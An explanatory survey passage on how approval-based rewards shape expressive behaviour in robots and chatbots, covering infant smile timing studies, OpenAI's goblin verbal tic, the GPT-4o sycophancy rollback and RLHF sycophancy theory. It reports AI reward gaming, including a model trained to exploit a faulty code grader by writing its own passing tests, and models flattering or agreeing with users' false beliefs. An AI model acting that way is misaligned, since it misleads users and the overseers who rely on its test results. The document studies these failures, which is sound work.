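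Other robots have adapted to an audience without learning new behaviour. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025), a review of live comedy systems, describes a robot comedian from 2010 that chose each joke based on the audience's reaction to the last. The review suggests that audiences may have been responding partly to the novelty of such shows. If so, a reward based on laughter would overstate the robot's skill until the novelty wore off. Researchers have also begun to use signals that people can't easily fake. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned from people's brain activity about as well as from a detailed hand-written reward.

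The clearest opportunity for gaming the reward comes from a text model with no face. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a humour model whose reward depends on how much laughter another model, acting as the audience, predicts. The researchers added "Haha!" to the end of the humour model's replies in 500 conversations. This raised the laughter part of the score in 88% of them, by an average of 6.36 nats, a logarithmic unit. That increase corresponds to multiplying the predicted probability of laughter by nearly 580.

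The researchers added the laughter themselves, so the test shows that the reward could be gamed, not that the program had learned to game it. To fix this, they deleted laughter from the text before scoring it and left the reply itself unchanged. This removes the reward for adding laughter, but a program might still find other phrases that the audience model associates with laughter.

The audience model may have predicted laughter correctly, since people who write "haha" in a chat often get a "haha" back. If so, this is a small example of Yudkowsky's second argument. A perfect predictor of laughter would still reward "Haha!", because laughter is only a proxy for a good joke.

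### What infants' smiles seem to be for

Designers who use smiles as a reward have to infer from a person's face what that person wants. Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan (2015), in *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, tried to do this for babies. They used weekly recordings of 13 mothers playing face to face with their infants, who were between 4 and 17 weeks old.

Their method, inverse optimal control, is closely related to the inverse reinforcement learning behind the reversing car. The researchers first modelled how a mother's smiles responded to her baby's. They then considered four possible goals for the baby: to maximise the time when both were smiling, only the mother was, only the baby was, or neither was. For each goal, they calculated the best times for the baby to start and stop smiling, and compared these with what the baby did.

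Ten of the 13 mothers timed their smiles as if they wanted themselves and their babies to smile at the same time. Eleven of the 13 babies timed theirs as if they wanted the mother to smile while they were not smiling.

A baby with that goal still has to smile sometimes. As an invented example, suppose a mother stops after smiling alone for 5 seconds, but a one-second smile from her baby keeps her smiling for another 5. A baby who never smiles gets only 5 seconds of her smiling, while one who smiles for one second in every six keeps her smiling alone for the other five.

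The researchers then programmed this timing into Diego-San, UCSD's robot child, and used CERT to detect when people smiled. Thirty-two students spent three minutes with each of four versions of the robot. One used the infants' timing, one replayed smiles from the previous student's session, one mirrored the student's smiles, and one combined the infants' timing with extra mirroring. The version that used only the infants' timing produced the most time in which the student smiled and the robot did not.

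Two of the three comparisons were almost certain to favor the infants' timing. A robot that mirrors every smile leaves a person hardly any time to smile alone, and extra mirroring has the same effect to a lesser degree. The replaying robot was the only fair comparison, and the infants' timing did significantly better than that too (p = .011). The result shows that the timing works on adults, but not that babies use it for that purpose, because a strategy can have effects that nobody intended.

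The students also liked the robot more the longer they and the robot smiled at the same time. A robot that learned to maximise the time people spent smiling at it alone could therefore score well while being less likeable than one that smiled back.

Ruvolo and colleagues use "goal" to mean only that the timing of a baby's smiles tends to produce a certain state, as a thermostat tends to produce a certain temperature. They do not claim that babies are aware of it. They also acknowledge that they compared only four goals. They left out an obvious one, that the baby wants the mother to smile and doesn't care whether it is smiling itself. If smiling is also tiring, this goal would lead to much the same short smiles. The researchers mention another possibility, that babies stop smiling to calm themselves down.

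A larger study fits several of these explanations. Salvadori, Messinger and colleagues (2026), in *Smiling in time*, filmed 58 infants at 4 and 8 months with their mothers, their fathers and a stranger. When both were smiling, infants stopped at more than eight times the adults' rate. Adults smiling alone stopped at twice the rate of adults whose baby was smiling too, so a baby's smile prolongs the adult's, as the 2015 strategy requires.

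If babies stopped smiling because they had got the smile they wanted, however, they should stop sooner when the adult is smiling than when the adult isn't. Salvadori and colleagues found that babies stopped at a rate about a third higher when the adult was smiling, but the difference was not significant, and babies' smiles may simply be short.

The difficulty is the same one Yudkowsky described for the recogniser. Several goals fit the same smiles, and the choice among them depends partly on which ones the researchers thought to test. More recordings of ordinary play would not help much, because the goals mostly lead to the same behaviour there. Changing what a smile achieves would be more useful. For example, an adult could keep smiling only as long as the baby does. A baby who wants to see the adult smile should then learn to hold its own smile for longer, while a baby trying to calm down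 should not.

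## Observation of deployed language models trained on approval

A chatbot's counterpart to facial expression is its manner, which can be brisk, chummy or flattering. Developers shape that manner partly by rewarding answers that people or programs score highly. They can search enormous numbers of the chatbot's answers for odd habits, whereas the final test of NICO covered only 60 faces. In a few cases, developers have traced an unwanted habit to a particular reward.

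### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched its GPT-5.1 model, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model used the words as metaphors, and might call a fault in somebody's code a "little goblin".

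The increase did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 produced a bigger one. This time OpenAI found that the goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Choosing it gave the model standing instructions to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses.

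Instructions to be playful could explain some of this even if the reward had no effect. OpenAI therefore compared answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning, setting those that mentioned goblins or gremlins against answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had made no difference to the reward, this would have happened in about half. OpenAI does not report how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were.

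Even a small advantage can make an expression common, because it compounds over many rounds of training. Suppose one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin, and each round of training raises the odds by 10%. After 50 rounds, the odds are about 117 times as high, and about one answer in ten mentions a goblin.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. Later training could then strengthen it. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the text it receives. If those examples mention goblins, the model learns to mention them too, and its next answers contain more of them, even without a reward. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins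 and gremlins in the fine-tuning examples for its next model, GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures fell. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without one. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for relevant mentions. The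 instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

### The goblins and the four questions

The model learned the habit from evaluative feedback, at least at first, although GPT-5.5 may have picked up much of it by imitation. People seem to have read the habit as expression. Users described ChatGPT's manner as overfamiliar, and OpenAI's staff found the goblins funny, but nobody tested what readers thought the goblins conveyed.

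The model departed most clearly from OpenAI's intent outside the Nerdy setting. Mentioning goblins is a reasonable way to follow an instruction to be playful, but OpenAI designed the reward for one personality and the habit appeared in all of them. Even within that personality, nobody had asked for the same few creatures repeatedly. This looks more like an inherited trait than gaming of the reward, because the answers were still playful and the quirk came from the program that scored them.

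OpenAI has better evidence of the cause than the UCSD group had for Einstein's moustache. The reward favoured the words, the words were most common where the reward applied, and the two rates rose together during training. Confirming the cause would take a pair of training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI reports no such pair. Its fixes changed the reward and the data together, so a later drop in the words' use would not show which change mattered.

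The account also comes from the developer, OpenAI, which chose the figures. Outsiders cannot check them without OpenAI's rewards and training data. The instruction in Codex is an exception, because users had found it before OpenAI explained it.

### How far a rewarded habit spreads

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of the spread on much smaller models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which anyone can download, on answers that all mentioned goblins. Some runs included a persona prompt during training, such as an instruction to be a competitive person, and others did not. The figures below are averages over three persona prompts.

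| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a persona | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With a persona | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without, then with | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training with a persona had almost no effect under other prompts when it came first, but when it followed training without a persona, mentions under those prompts rose from 46.4% to 68.0%. How far a habit spreads therefore depends on what the model learned earlier.

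Zhao and colleagues think a model has a default persona that influences its answers under every prompt. If a training prompt leaves the model close to that default, training changes that persona and the habit spreads to other prompts. To test this, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its usual state. Habits learned under more distant prompts spread less, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in another.

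When Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins only under the opening sentence of the Nerdy instructions, the habit stayed mostly with that prompt, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between it and the others. This suggests that something else helped the habit spread in ChatGPT, and the reused answers are an obvious candidate. But Qwen3-4B was trained to imitate examples rather than with rewards, so the comparison is only approximate.

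Another of their experiments shows that reward can spread a habit without any reused answers. They trained the same model on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test and the test ran without an error. During training, the prompt always told the model that it was an expert programmer. Afterwards, the model exploited the fault while giving a wrong solution in 49.8% of answers under that prompt, 41.8% with no prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to exploit the fault. The last figure suggests that an instruction may not correct a rewarded habit.

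Penalizing changes to how the model answers without a prompt worked better. It cut the cheating to 0.2% or less under all four prompts tested. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, nearly as much as it did without the penalty, although the results varied between runs.

### An update that flattered

A company may be more willing to publish a story about goblins than one about a fault that could hurt people, but OpenAI had already published an account of such a fault in 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" to mean an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance through flattery or agreement. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

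OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, its observations had led it to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second post, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

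An example with invented numbers shows how a reward can lose its influence while its own scores stay the same.

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total, thumbs weighted 20% | Total, thumbs weighted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The main reward prefers the frank answer throughout. Once the thumbs make up more than 40% of the total, training favours flattery anyway.

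OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial could not have been much of a safeguard, because it measured roughly what the new reward measured. People who give flattery a thumbs-up will probably also prefer the flattering version in a trial. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

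This case gives stronger evidence than the goblin case that the behavior was unintended, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The evidence about cause is weaker, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and withdrawing the update undid all the changes together.

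The two posts also differ slightly on how new the use of ratings was. The first says OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, while the second says this update added a reward based on that data. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought this was the first such reward. In a comment reproduced in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, he called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all.

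### When a learned reward favours agreement

Training on approval makes a model more flattering only if raters prefer flattery to the alternative. People's general readiness to praise is not enough, since equal praise for every answer favours none. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how strong the preference for flattery has to be. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that used people's comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

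A user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and add that he thinks it does. Some of the model's possible answers agree with him and others correct him. As with the drawer-opening arm, training at strength $\beta$ multiplies each answer's share by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. If training is weak, comparing the average rewards is enough.

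Those rewards come from raters. Shapira and colleagues consider every pair of one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, and write $P$ for the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing one. In the usual kind of reward model, the deciding statistic is

$$B = \text{average of } \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

with each pair weighted by how likely the untrained model is to produce those answers. If $B$ is positive, the learned reward favours agreement on average.

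A majority for agreement does not guarantee this. Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But the statistic is

$$0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09$$

so weak training makes the model agree less. A few cases of strong disapproval can outweigh a mild and general liking for flattery. A thumbs-down counts the same whether the user was irritated or appalled, but appalling answers should still collect more of them.

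The theorem assumes that each answer has a single underlying score and that a rater's choice depends only on the difference between two scores. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which raters' choices don't follow this pattern and the statistic indicates the wrong direction. They also show how large $B$ must be to remain reliable when the fit is imperfect.

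Strong training can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections get 0 and the other 5%, which are superb, get 5. The average reward is then 1 for agreement and 0.25 for correction. At a training strength of $\beta = 0.1$, agreement becomes more common. At $\beta = 1$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is 2.7 for agreement and 8.4 for correction, so correction becomes more common because of the few superb answers. Similarly, a few highly rewarded flattering answers could make agreement more common even when the average reward favours correction.

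The change also depends on how often the model agreed with false beliefs before training. If it agreed with a share $p$ of them, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a model that agreed half the time and about 0.01 for one that agreed 1% of the time.

The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user above correction. They added a user's doubt or mistaken guess to standard factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt, and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and correcting answers scored higher on most.

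They then had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less on the others. This is mostly expected, since choosing by a reward ought to produce more of what the reward favours, but it does show that the bias carried over to answers from another model. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

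The size of the bias is uncertain. The researchers told the model either to agree or to correct, which may also have changed its tone, so the reward models may have given higher scores partly for an encouraging style. At least one question, about a favourite colour, contained no false belief to correct.

Their proposed remedy lowers the reward for answers that agree with a false belief by just enough to keep such agreement as common as it was before training. They prove that this is the smallest change that works, but they did not test it. The remedy needs a program that detects agreement, and a model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

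They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people tend to prefer answers that share their false beliefs. Users who rate ChatGPT's replies are in that position, as were the participants who rewarded NICO for its reactions to their own stories.

### Warmth, agreement and style

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, argue that researchers should measure tics and sycophancy separately. Researchers can measure a tic by counting how often a model uses a phrase, but to identify sycophancy they have to check whether the model's agreement was warranted. A tic can also appear without sycophancy. For example, GPT-5.4 could have mentioned a goblin while telling a user that he was wrong.

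Their review describes two recent studies of models agreeing with users. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people, advice that validated participants made them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, but they trusted and preferred the assistants that gave it. A reward based on their ratings would have encouraged that advice. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often on consequential tasks and agreed more with users' false beliefs, especially when users expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. This resembles the spread of the goblins, in that training aimed at tone also changed what the models endorsed.

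The review found few comparable measurements for the newest models. In Anthropic's own automated audit, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average sycophancy score of 1.60 and Opus 5 had 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. These scores do not measure how often either model flatters people in ordinary use. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict its users.

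Most stylistic habits of language models have not been traced to a cause. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) discusses the overuse of a figure in which a writer corrects a word to a stronger one, as in "a good meal, no, a magnificent one". It suggests that raters like the confidence of such corrections, but acknowledges that this is an inference. The paper compares trained models with human writers, and only a comparison with the same models before preference training could show whether that training caused the habit.

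### From words to movements

These mechanisms require a proxy that scores some habit slightly too high and enough training for that advantage to accumulate, so they don't depend on words. Something similar has already happened with Pepper, a robot whose gestures came from a language model. After fine-tuning on people's ratings, it used the same four or five gestures for every occasion.

A robot's body limits the habits it can develop. A language model can produce any word it has learned, whereas Nikola's program could adjust only 14 numbers and could not make a face that its actuators didn't allow. Some surprises are still possible within such limits, such as the Einstein head's imitation of a chin bulge.

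Robots also get far fewer ratings than language models. OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, while each person who taught the 2018 version of NICO gave 21 rewards. If people preferred a smile with one raised eyebrow in 52% of comparisons, a researcher would need about 4,900 comparisons to have a good chance of distinguishing that preference from luck. A robot with a few hundred ratings is therefore more likely to learn a quirk from one tutor's taste, or from a chance pattern in the ratings, than from a slight public preference.

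However, a program can train for a long time on only a few ratings. Once a reward model has learned from a few hundred comparisons, a simulated robot can practise against it millions of times, and any error in the reward model can grow during that training, as the goblins did.

A habit could also spread from one of a robot's jobs to another if the same network controls both. For example, a robot rewarded for clowning in a hospital's children's ward might also pull faces at the reception desk. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the robot's neutral behaviour throughout training, even if nobody is rewarding it.

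A habit of smirking would be harder to find than the goblins. OpenAI could search text for a word, but the hospital would need software to detect smirks in video, and the recogniser that had supplied the reward would probably count them as smiles.
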